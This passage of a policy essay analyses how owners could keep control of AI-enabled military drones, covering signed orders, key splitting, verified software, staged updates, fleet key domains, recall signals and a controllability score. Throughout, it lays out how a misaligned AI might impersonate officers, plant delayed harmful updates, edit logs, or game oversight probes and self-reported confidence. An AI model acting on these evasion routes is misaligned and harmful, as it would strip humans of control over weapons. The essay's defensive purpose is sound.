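- turns weapons that are defending a base into weapons that attack;
- hands software a decision that a person used to make.

Stopping an attack should be easier than starting one, so a single officer should be able to cancel a mission that took two to approve. But an AI could then impersonate one officer and cancel the missions of loyal units trying to resist it. The two signatures that launched a mission should therefore be enough to restart it, by a route that avoids the network.

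### If jamming and speed make consent impossible

Many officers believe that an army that waits for human consent will lose to one that doesn't. Keeping control of its weapons is of little use to a country that then loses the war. The April doctrine argues that the speed of future warfare and the enemy's progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". There is some support for this in Ukraine, where Semafor reports that AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

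Requiring an operator to confirm each strike can greatly reduce how many drones succeed. Suppose 80 of 100 drones would complete their missions with a working link, but jamming cuts off 60 percent of those 80 before an operator can confirm the strike. If drones can't strike without confirmation, only 32 succeed. Requiring confirmation also limits defense against fast attacks. If 100 attacking drones arrive within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to confirm each interception, one operator can confirm only 12.

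This argument is mostly right for defence, and the directive already exempts supervised weapons that protect bases and vehicles from massed attacks. Those weapons may fire only at objects. They could still do harm if an AI made friendly aircraft look hostile, but they can't easily be used against a government.

An operator often can't consent to an attack during the flight, but an officer who is with the drones can consent before launch by signing a permit, which needs no radio link. For example, the permit could allow 40 drones to attack one type of target in one valley during the next 12 minutes. If a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed fail because the target moves away or the permit expires too soon, 72 of the 100 drones still succeed, compared with 80 for drones with no limits and 32 for drones that need a live link. The owner gives up eight successful attacks in exchange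 for a known limit on what can go wrong.

These figures are invented, and the limits might be a greater disadvantage against an enemy that moves quickly. Owners could then sign for larger areas and longer periods. A misaligned AI would also benefit from looser limits, and could fake an attack to try to get them. Limits set in advance also don't prevent an attack on a false target inside the approved valley. But instead of the loss of the whole stockpile, the owners would risk only the damage that 40 drones can do before somebody has to sign again.

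### Whether a supplier should hold a veto

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set its own release rules by contract. Its models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it wanted assurances that the military would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defence Secretary Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them for anything the Pentagon considered lawful. AP reports that he then sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, that Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using its chatbot, Claude, and that Anthropic sued.

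Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought they might prove critical for national defence but that current models were too unreliable to power them. He offered to help with research to improve them.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It planned to keep its models in data centres and to run *classifiers*, programs that screen what a model is asked to do. Transformer cites a source in The Verge, familiar with the negotiations, who doubted that classifiers would give OpenAI a veto. A classifier can't confirm that a person reviewed a target before the strike, and the source believed that OpenAI could not use one to block anything the government had determined was legal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told his staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

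The White House has since moved to stop suppliers from vetoing the use of their AI systems. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the June memorandum calls for contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that national security agencies rely on. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of acting against this policy.

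A switch that lets a supplier turn off an army's AI could also be used by anyone who breaks into the supplier. A misaligned AI running on the supplier's own computers might not need to break in, and it could disable loyal forces just as an attack began. The power to modify a model remotely is more dangerous because, like a corrupted firmware update, it could change what the AI does and not only turn it off. Supplier control is also open to a democratic objection, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board.

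But the developer may be the first to learn that a model is misaligned. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after finding out what its agents had been doing. Under the memorandum, a company that found misalignment in a model the military was using could not switch it off, and the model would stay in its role until the Pentagon decided to act. Officials who had just fought a supplier over access might suspect that its warning was a bargaining tactic.

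A company that can refuse to sell for a given purpose has less power than one that holds a switch, but its refusal creates no way into the network. The power to refuse is probably worth protecting for that reason, though it won't stop a determined government, which can buy from someone else. Companies in China hardly have this power, because the law there compels them to cooperate with state security organs on request, as Mishra and colleagues note.

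The emergency power to suspend a model would be safer with several government officials, each able to use it alone, than with a company. The law could require suppliers to warn all of these officials within hours of finding signs of misalignment, so that no single official could bury the warning. This works only if the army can fight without the model. If suspending it would leave every brigade without targets or interceptors, no official will dare to do it in a war.

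## Securing the command network and its software

Computers enforce the release rules, so an intruder who breaks into them may be able to get around the rules. Someone who has copied both keys can meet a two-signature requirement, and someone who can rewrite the program that counts drones could exceed a cap of 20 a day. To protect the network, an owner would sign orders, guard the keys, put separate jobs on separate computers, control updates, check what software each weapon is running and keep logs that an intruder can't edit. Engineers know how to do all of this, but American practice is well behind.

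### Orders that prove where they came from

The sender's device signs each order with a secret key, and the drone rejects anything without a valid signature. The signed part must include a number or a time that never repeats, or someone could record a genuine order and send it again later, which is called a replay attack. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) reports that testers found this weakness even in software written for HACMS, a Pentagon research programme to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. Encryption also hides the order's contents, but that matters less for control, because an enemy who can read orders learns the plan but still needs to forge an order to command the weapons.

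A valid signature shouldn't let the sender issue every command. A NATO standard lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone, but it divides control into levels. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that one station might point the camera while only another may change the route. An AI that schedules repairs could have a key that only lets it read battery levels.

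Signatures can't stop jamming. Cofer and colleagues therefore required their aircraft to carry out a planned lost-link behaviour whenever the radio link failed.

### Guarding and splitting the keys

If a signing key is in an ordinary computer's memory, an intruder can copy it and use it for months. A security chip can instead hold the key and sign on request without ever releasing it. An intruder who controls the computer can still ask the chip for signatures, but only until someone disconnects the machine. If a person must press a button on the chip for each signature, the intruder also needs that person to press it.

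The owner can also split a key so that no single person holds it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. To let any two of three people recover a secret number s, choose a random number r and draw the line

f(x) = s + r·x.

Each person receives one point on the line. If s is 7 and r is 3, the points are (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore s, its value at zero. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so one person alone learns nothing useful. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime, which removes some weaknesses. Newer methods let the holders produce a joint signature without ever assembling the key in one place, where an intruder could steal it.

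If each of the three holders has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised in a year, an intruder has about a 0.7 percent chance of getting two or more of the shares that year. The risks would not be independent if all the holders kept their shares on the same brand of device.

### Verified software on a quadcopter and a helicopter

A drone's targeting software is large, changes often and may contain an AI that nobody fully understands, so it should not be able to alter the flight controls, radio keys or fuze. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program is the best public test of whether software can enforce that separation.

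DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the HACMS programme in 2012. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed it, explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that they had in mind attackers who knew everything about the vehicle, including its source code, but could not touch it. They concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them to hit many vehicles at once, which is also why remote attacks are the main worry for a stockpile.

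A *red team* of professional testers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles. They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team also compromised the other aircraft, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, within an hour. The Little Bird is a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

The engineers then rebuilt the software using *formal methods*, which are mathematical proofs, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, but a proof can cover every possible input. After 16 months the quadcopter ran about 80,000 lines of new code, and the team had proved three things about it:

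- It was free of a large class of memory errors that hackers commonly exploit.
- It ignored every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials.
- It eventually acted on every valid message that reached it.

The red team got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

For the next, harder test, the engineers gave the quadcopter two computers, one to fly it and one to handle the radio and the camera. On the second they installed seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access. It kept the radio software in one compartment and ordinary, unverified camera software in another. The red team received full administrator control of the camera compartment and could run any code there. During a flight they destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the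 flight. They also failed to break into either aircraft from outside.

In the last phase, the attacks came from insiders and suppliers. One used a maintenance device carrying malware, and another used a camera that arrived with malware installed. Neither attack made the helicopter leave its permitted zone.

On an attack drone, the targeting AI should be isolated as the camera software was. It could then propose a target but could not change the flight boundary or sign an order.

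### What verification costs

Designing and writing seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years, and proving them correct took 11 more. At that rate, proving all 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software correct would take about 96 person-years. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the parts that everything else depends on.

That cost is small when spread across a large fleet. If a person-year costs $250,000, a proof like seL4's would cost $2.75 million, or about $14 per drone for a fleet of 200,000. seL4 itself is already free to use. The hardware may be the bigger obstacle. The quadcopter carried a second computer to run seL4, and extra weight and parts are hard to justify on a $5,000 drone that weighs less than 20 pounds.

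DARPA reports that parts of the government and industry have adopted the tools. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says on its *SMACCM* page that in December 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most influential programme from ten years earlier.

### What the proofs did not cover

Darren Cofer, one of the engineers, told reporters that his team had proved its systems had no exploitable vulnerabilities, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, called the results revolutionary but reported that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Both accounts can be right, because the remaining vulnerabilities were mostly ones the proofs did not cover.

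Some specifications were wrong. One aircraft broke out of its permitted area, and a ground vehicle crashed into obstacles because the engineers had modelled its braking badly. The programme assumed that the hardware was sound. It also left much of communications security out of its scope, and the final vehicles had weaknesses there. Other users misunderstood the tools and thought the guarantees were stronger than they were.

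Cofer and colleagues deliberately left open the gap that matters most to an owner worried about AI. They assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, and they admit there is no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over that user's identity. An AI with a stolen key could therefore have commanded the verified helicopter as easily as its owner could. A targeting AI could have misdirected the helicopter without the key.

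Six-week tests by human hackers in the mid-2010s are weak evidence about what an AI could do now. But a proof holds regardless of the attacker's skill, as long as its assumptions are true, so even a more skilled attacker has to find an assumption that fails. Tests of CompCert, a verified *compiler* (a program that turns source code into processor instructions), showed a similar pattern. Researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no errors in the part with a proof.

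### Updates, approved software and logs

Even a drone with a verified core needs new software. An owner could release an update like this:

1. Two organisations each compile the approved source code and compare the results. If the results differ, somebody or something has changed one of them.
2. The supplier, the army's test unit and an office independent of both sign the update. The drone refuses it without all three signatures.
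3. Soldiers install it on 1 percent of the fleet and fly those drones for two weeks, then on 10 percent, then on most of the rest.
4. A fifth of the fleet always stays one version behind.

Releasing an update in stages catches only faults that appear during the rollout. A misaligned AI that had slipped in a harmful change could set it to activate three months later. Testers can look for this by setting the clocks forward on some drones, but they would miss a change that was triggered by a signal instead of a date. The last step limits the damage in that case, because 40,000 of the 200,000 drones would still be running the old software. Those drones would also still have the flaws the update was meant to fix, so the owner might make an exception for urgent repairs.

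The owner then needs to check what software each weapon is running. When the drone starts, a security chip can calculate a *hash* of its software, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character changes. A technician's device sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint together. Because the number is new each time, a compromised drone can't replay an old answer. The technician should connect by cable and compare the fingerprint with an approved list that doesn't come from the command network. This method, called *attestation*, detects altered software but not harmful software that the owner approved.

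An intruder will want to edit the logs that record who did what. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. An AI that controlled the logging computer could recompute all the hashes, so every few minutes that computer should send its latest hash to an outside office through hardware that carries data in only one direction. The AI could then stop the log, which people would notice, but it couldn't secretly change last week's entries. Someone still has to read the log and act on any warnings, as OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face showed.

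### What auditors found in American weapons

The best-known public audit dates from 2018, when the Government Accountability Office reported that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers had routinely found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A team of two got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. In another case, developers had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. In 2021 the same office looked at five weapon programmes and found that three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements.

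These weapons came from programmes that take many years and cost billions, and that have far more time for security than a company making $5,000 drones has. But a small drone has much less software to secure, and its maker can design it from scratch.

### The Army's prototype command network

The US Army is building a network called Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It gave Anduril, a defence company, about $100 million for a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among the partners. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

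On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official whose job included authorising such systems, signed a memo on the prototype. Chiulli found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Stone reports for Reuters that Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk", because an adversary would probably gain lasting, undetectable access.

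An AI intruder would want a network with these weaknesses. If the Army can't limit what each user sees, one stolen account may expose a lot, and if it can't see what users do, nobody will notice the theft. The prototype was also used to fire weapons. According to Reuters, Anduril later that month described soldiers firing 26 live howitzer missions with it.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, replied that the memo was part of a process for ranking and mitigating vulnerabilities. That is a fair point, since prototypes are meant to expose flaws early. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes a complaint that officials had documented their grievances instead of talking them through. Discussion may well be faster, but the public would not have learned of the problem without the written memo.

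The Army gave a fuller answer in August 2026. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials say teams continuously scan new software, when they add it and while it is in use. Every application also goes through a risk assessment and a technical review, and Army Cyber Command has tested the network's defences over the past year. This is a real improvement, but it mostly addresses Chiulli's third complaint, that nobody could vouch for the software. Scanning code doesn't limit what each user can see or let the Army track its users. The Army may have fixed those problems too, but it has published no follow-up to the memo that would let an outsider check. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* now calls the network "ready to scale".

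### The Pentagon's rules on AI-written code

*Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026) put new Pentagon software rules into force in September 2026. The rules treat AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-written change to a function that is critical for security or safety, and all AI-written code goes through the same or similar checks as code written by people. Teams must record which models and versions they used and keep a verifiable history of how each program was built. Independent government testers must periodically attack the software. Harper notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) that developers remain accountable for what the AI writes.

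These rules would make it harder for an AI to slip a harmful change into a weapon's software, but they depend on reviewers having time to read carefully. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, a team that writes 2,000 lines a week needs ten hours of review. If AI raises the team's output to 20,000 lines, the review takes 100 hours, or two and a half full-time reviewers, and a manager in a hurry would be tempted to let people skim. Automatic checks can do some of the review. Facebook built a tool that examines each change in under ten minutes and makes developers fix what it finds before they can add the code. Such tools look for a few common types of mistake and would miss a deliberate change that contained none of them.

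Code.mil's *Play*, a Pentagon guide to AI agents, warns that AI-written code complicates the official list of a program's components because its origin differs from that of human-written code.

The rules don't apply to software funded by research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Researchers need that freedom, but a prototype can become important before its formal status changes. The NGC2 prototype was used to fire live artillery while officials were still finding basic faults in it.

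Pressure to buy quickly has the same effect. In July 2025 Hegseth rescinded drone policies that he considered restrictive and let colonels and officers of equal rank buy small drones for their units. There is a good argument for buying quickly, because drone designs change every few months and a drone that waits six months for approval may be obsolete when it arrives. But signed orders and security chips need not slow purchases much. An owner could thoroughly vet one radio-and-key module and require every manufacturer to use it, although any flaw in the module would then affect every drone that carried it.

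### Dividing the fleet

An owner can limit the loss from a stolen key by dividing the fleet into *key domains*, groups of weapons that obey different sets of keys. Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance of compromising any given domain in a year. With a single domain, the owner loses the whole fleet one year in twenty. With ten equal, independent domains, the owner loses at least one domain in about 40 percent of years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The expected loss is 5 percent of the fleet a year either way, but the chance of losing all ten domains in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

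Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the fleet the intruder needs. The table gives the chance per year that an intruder captures at least a given share of it.

| Share captured | One domain | Ten domains | 100 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth | 5% | 40% | 2.8% |
| At least a fifth | 5% | 8.6% | 1 in 10 million |
| At least three-tenths | 5% | 1.2% | Negligible |
| At least half | 5% | 0.006% | Negligible |

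If a tenth of the fleet is enough to disable the government, dividing it into ten domains makes the owner eight times worse off. Davidson thought that 10 percent of an automated force might be enough for a coup. The owner must therefore make each domain too small to be decisive on its own, counting only the drones that are ready to fly. If one domain is taken over, the others must also be able to fight back without all waiting for instructions from the same headquarters.

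A hundred domains would in theory solve most of this problem, but at least one would be taken over in 99 percent of years. Each domain would need its own keys, staff and spares, and units from different domains would find it harder to share drones in a battle. Security teams divided among so many domains would probably also be worse, which would raise each domain's 5 percent yearly risk of being taken over.

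### How a shared part undoes the division

All these figures depend on the domains failing independently, and giving each of the ten domains its own keys doesn't ensure that. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a widely used cryptographic library, let attackers read secret keys from affected computers without leaving a trace. If all ten domains had used that library, this one flaw could have exposed all their keys.

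Engineers who study reliability describe this with the share β of failures that have a common cause. If p is the yearly chance that a domain fails, then

P(all domains fail) ≈ β × p.

If a fifth of the 5 percent risk comes from a shared component, the owner loses everything about one year in a hundred, rather than one in ten trillion with no shared component. Adding more domains hardly changes the one-in-a-hundred risk.

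The shared component could be a supplier, an AI model or a piece of code. The Army has chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer of its new network, together with Palantir, according to Breaking Defense (2026). MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's September rules make "Default to Enterprise Reuse" a basic principle, so teams should reuse existing software before they write or buy more. Reuse saves money and avoids some bad code, but it also raises β. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, and warns that a whole workforce of AI systems could descend from a few compromised ones.

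Buying ten different versions of everything would also be a mistake, since most would be worse than the best one. A verified microkernel that all the domains share is probably safer than ten unverified ones. The owner could use the same few small, verified parts in every domain and vary the rest, especially the targeting models, the signing offices and the companies that deliver updates.

Even domains with nothing in common face the same attackers. Suppose a fleet is divided into ten domains. In 19 years out of 20 no serious attacker appears, and in the other year an AI attacks with a 90 percent chance of breaking into each domain. Each domain's average risk is 4.5 percent a year, but the chance of losing all ten in a year is 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent. Dividing the fleet protects well against scattered thefts and bad luck, but much less well against a single very capable intruder.

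### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If r flaws remain and the attacker has a chance a of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − a)^r.

Suppose the software has 50 flaws, the defender removes 45, and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding each of the remaining five. The attacker then has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. Now suppose better AI lets the defender remove 49 flaws but also raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 50 percent. The attacker's chance of success falls to 50 percent, a small gain for the defender. But stored drones that nobody has updated still have five flaws, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one of those rises to 97 percent.

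The argument that the attacker has the advantage rests mostly on that delay. Armies are slow to repair fielded systems, as the correction of only one flaw in 20 suggests, and technicians may have to update stored drones one by one. An AI can also search many networks cheaply, as the runs on AISI's hardened cyber range showed.

Defenders also have advantages. They have the source code, can search it before any drone leaves the factory, and can remove a flaw from every new drone with one repair. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. The contest was more than a year ago, and today's models would probably do much better. However, repairing a copy of a program is easier than installing the repair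 on 200,000 drones.

AI could help defenders most by writing proofs. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, and seL4's proof is about 480,000 lines long. An AI could write most of such a proof, and the owner wouldn't need to trust it, because a small, separate program checks every step. A misaligned AI could waste the owner's time with bad proofs, but it would struggle to get a false one past a sound checker. People would still have to write the specification, which was the source of the error in the HACMS aircraft's flight boundary. If an AI wrote both the specification and the proof, it could prove that the drone met a harmful specification.

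AI probably helps a drone's owner more than an attacker if the drone's software is new, small and carefully designed, and helps the attacker more if the software is large, old or slow to update. Most of the drones that the Pentagon plans to buy don't exist yet, so it can still choose which kind of software they run. Whether AI favours the owner also depends on how the owner uses its defensive AI. A model that finds and repairs flaws in weapon software needs to read all of that software, and repairs would be quickest if the model could install them itself. A misaligned model with that access would have a list of the weaknesses it had found and a way to change every drone. Its repairs should therefore need the same three signatures as any other update, and none of the signing keys should be on a computer that it can reach.

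## Recalling weapons and testing that control holds

Even a well-secured network may fail, and its owner might discover a takeover only after drones have left the ground. The owner would then have four ways to stop them.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall order | The owner sends a signed order to return, land or disarm | Jamming can block it, and an AI in the network can withhold it |
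| Lost-link behaviour | The drone turns back or lands when its radio goes silent | An enemy can trigger it by jamming |
| Timed shutdown | A clock in the drone disarms it at a set time | It does nothing before the deadline, and may stop a genuine attack |
| Destruction by other forces | Guns, jammers or interceptors bring the drone down | It is slow against large numbers, and needs forces outside the captured network |

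Like the expiring permits for fuzes, a timed shutdown needs no radio link, so the owner mainly has to choose how long the drone stays dangerous. As a last resort, the owner can destroy the drone. In September 2009 the US Air Force had to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers, a large armed drone, over Afghanistan, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). Hundreds of small drones would be much harder to stop than one large aircraft.

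In a NASA paper on contingency management, Fern writes that drones usually return to base when they lose their control link. But procedures vary between aircraft and missions, American civil airspace has no standard one, and aircraft don't always do what their crews expect. An owner with dozens of drone models may therefore have dozens of lost-link behaviours, and a commander who cuts the link needs to know all of them. A one-way drone cannot get home once it has used more than half its range, and one that turns back sooner will arrive with a live warhead unless its fuze disarms first.

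### A signal to stop or a signal to continue

A recall order is a *stop signal*, because the drone carries on unless it receives the order. The alternative is a *continue signal*, a message that the drone must receive at regular intervals. If the message doesn't arrive, the drone disarms. A continue signal extends positive control from the launch to the whole flight.

The table shows what happens to 100 drones in flight if a jammer cuts off 60 of them.

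| | The owner wants to stop the attack | The owner wants the attack to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | 40 stop, 60 carry on | All 100 carry on |
| Continue signal | All 100 stop | 40 carry on, 60 stop |

Radio links lose messages even when nobody is jamming them, so the drone has to tolerate a few gaps. If the owner sends a message every minute for an hour, and each message has an independent 10 percent chance of getting lost, a drone that stops after three misses in a row would wrongly end about 5 percent of flights. Waiting for five misses would cut that to about 1 in 2,000. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would then travel more than 8 kilometres after the owner stopped sending, instead of 5.

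As with permit renewals, a person outside the command network has to hold the key that signs the continue signal. Otherwise, an AI that took over the network could keep the drones flying.

Continue signals are most practical over the owner's own territory, because enemy jammers are mostly near the front. Captured drones would also do the owner the most harm over its own territory. A long-range drone could be designed to need a continue signal for its first hour of flight and then rely on a timer. If an AI launched drones without the key, they would disarm within minutes, although the AI might still redirect a drone on a genuine strike after the first hour.

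### Who should hold a kill switch

Whoever captures a kill switch can disarm the owner, so the owner has to choose carefully who holds it. Giving it to several people makes it more likely that someone can use it in an emergency, but also that someone will misuse it. If ten officers could each disable the whole fleet, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one would be compromised is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If each officer could instead disable only a different tenth of the fleet, that chance would be the same, but one compromised officer could no longer disable the rest. However, stopping the whole fleet would then take all ten officers.

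A soldier should be able to reverse the shutdown of drones on the ground by plugging in a cable, so that a false shutdown disables them for minutes rather than losing the battle. This doesn't work for a drone that has already crashed.

People can also trigger a stop by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays press accounts of a 2011 Pentagon test report in which an operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and started the self-destruct mechanism on a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter. The blogger doubts that a single key could do this, so the full story is probably more complicated.

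### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, another Fire Scout's lost-link behaviour failed during a test flight from a naval air station in Maryland. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The aircraft should then have returned to base, although Engadget reports that it should have circled. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

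Security Magazine reports that the aircraft came within 40 miles of the city and that its operators had no control of it for about half an hour. They regained control by switching to another ground control station. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) describes the aircraft as apparently unarmed.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the error combined with a user's unfortunate action. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, restricted how they could operate and changed the software.

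During the flight, the operators knew at once that the link had gone and could soon have seen that the aircraft was heading the wrong way, but they had little warning beforehand. Navy Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but those hours are evidence about lost-link behaviour only if the link failed during some of them. An owner should therefore count tests of each fallback separately from ordinary flying hours.

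The second ground station saved the flight after the automatic fallback had failed. It might not have helped against an AI that controlled both stations, which is a reason to keep one recall station off the main network.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing several of the Navy's autonomous boats out of a California harbour for a test. The autonomous boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea, but one of them lurched forward. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post quoting Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software had switched on and was moving the boat to get it 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible because the boat was roped to the towboat.

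The autonomous boat sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control, fell into the water. The autonomous boat then turned back towards him, and another captain had to steer between them while a third boat pulled him out, three minutes after the autonomous boat first sped up.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The people on the water had almost no warning. Engineers later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

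The button was a good remedy because a message alone could no longer turn on the autonomy, and an AI with access to the dock operator's controls could have sent the same message on purpose. The accident also shows that a recall order may be too slow. Headquarters would have had only three minutes to notice the problem, identify the boat and reach it, so somebody nearby needed a way to stop it by hand.

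A few weeks later, in another test, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second autonomous boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software had run the boat in the June accident. L3Harris defended its product and said the dock operator did not work for the company.

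Officials had a clear warning this time, because they knew that the first boat had stalled and the June accident had already shown that the software could misbehave. A rule requiring every other boat to stop when one stops responding might have prevented the collision.

### Sahoo's measure of control

An owner could measure how well it controls its weapons during each mission instead of waiting for an accident. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a score for this. Its framework covers AI agents that interpret orders, make plans and coordinate with one another. It lists six ways people could lose control of these agents, and gives each one a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control) and a level that triggers an alert.

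| Failure | What happens | What the measure tracks | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The AI understands an order differently from the officer who gave it | Agreement between the two meanings | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | The AI accepts a correction but barely changes its behaviour | Change achieved, divided by change ordered | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | The AI trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | Gap between their confidence in key assessments | 0.6 |
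| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share left of a budget for irreversible actions | 0.3 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the AI goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed briefing | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | One compromised drone makes the others defensive and harder to correct | Share of drones that respond and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

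The overall score is the lowest of the six:

C = min(m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄, m₅, m₆).

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the operators check more often. Below 0.6, the AI may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it needs approval for each action, and below 0.2 it must do something safe, such as returning to base or powering down. Software outside the AI enforces these limits, so the AI can't get around them by arguing.

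Sahoo illustrates this with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing:

| Minute | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones believe it | 0.64 |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one makes only 40 percent of the change | 0.58 |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs and flags the bad source | 0.71 |
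| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone | 0.86 |

The scenario is invented and the thresholds are untested. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against evidence.

Using the minimum is sensible because good performance on five measures can't hide a failure on the sixth. At minute 28 the six measures average 0.78, which would have led only to more checks, while the minimum is low enough to trigger restrictions on the drones. Using the minimum also causes more false alarms. If each measure had an independent 2 percent chance of reading too low at any check, at least one would do so in about 11 percent of checks (1 − 0.98⁶).

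Some of the numbers also need more work. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.0. Once it has spent more than 2.0, less than 60 percent remains, so the overall score drops below 0.6 and restrictions begin, long before the separate alert at 0.3. Sahoo also calculates the measure for corrections inconsistently. At minute 28, Sahoo divides the drone's 40 percent compliance by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, but the same division would make the starting value 1 instead of 0.92. Without the division, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, on the edge of the level where every action needs approval.

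The framework is probably better at detecting confusion and enemy trickery than deliberate deception by a misaligned AI. The belief measure depends partly on how confident the AI claims to be, so a deceptive AI could report whatever the operator thinks. Sahoo also suggests *control probes*, small harmless corrections that look like routine commands, on the theory that an AI will start ignoring minor corrections before major ones. A scheming AI would instead obey every minor correction until it needed to resist a major one.

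An enemy could also use false data to lower the score so that the owner's drones restrict themselves, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". This would act as a kill switch that the enemy could trigger without stealing a key. Sahoo recommends keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random, which would make the attack harder to plan but would not prevent it.

### How many trials are enough

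Suppose an owner wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drones ignore a recall order. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.

The owner therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate. If some trials fail, the owner needs more of them to support the same claim:

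| Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

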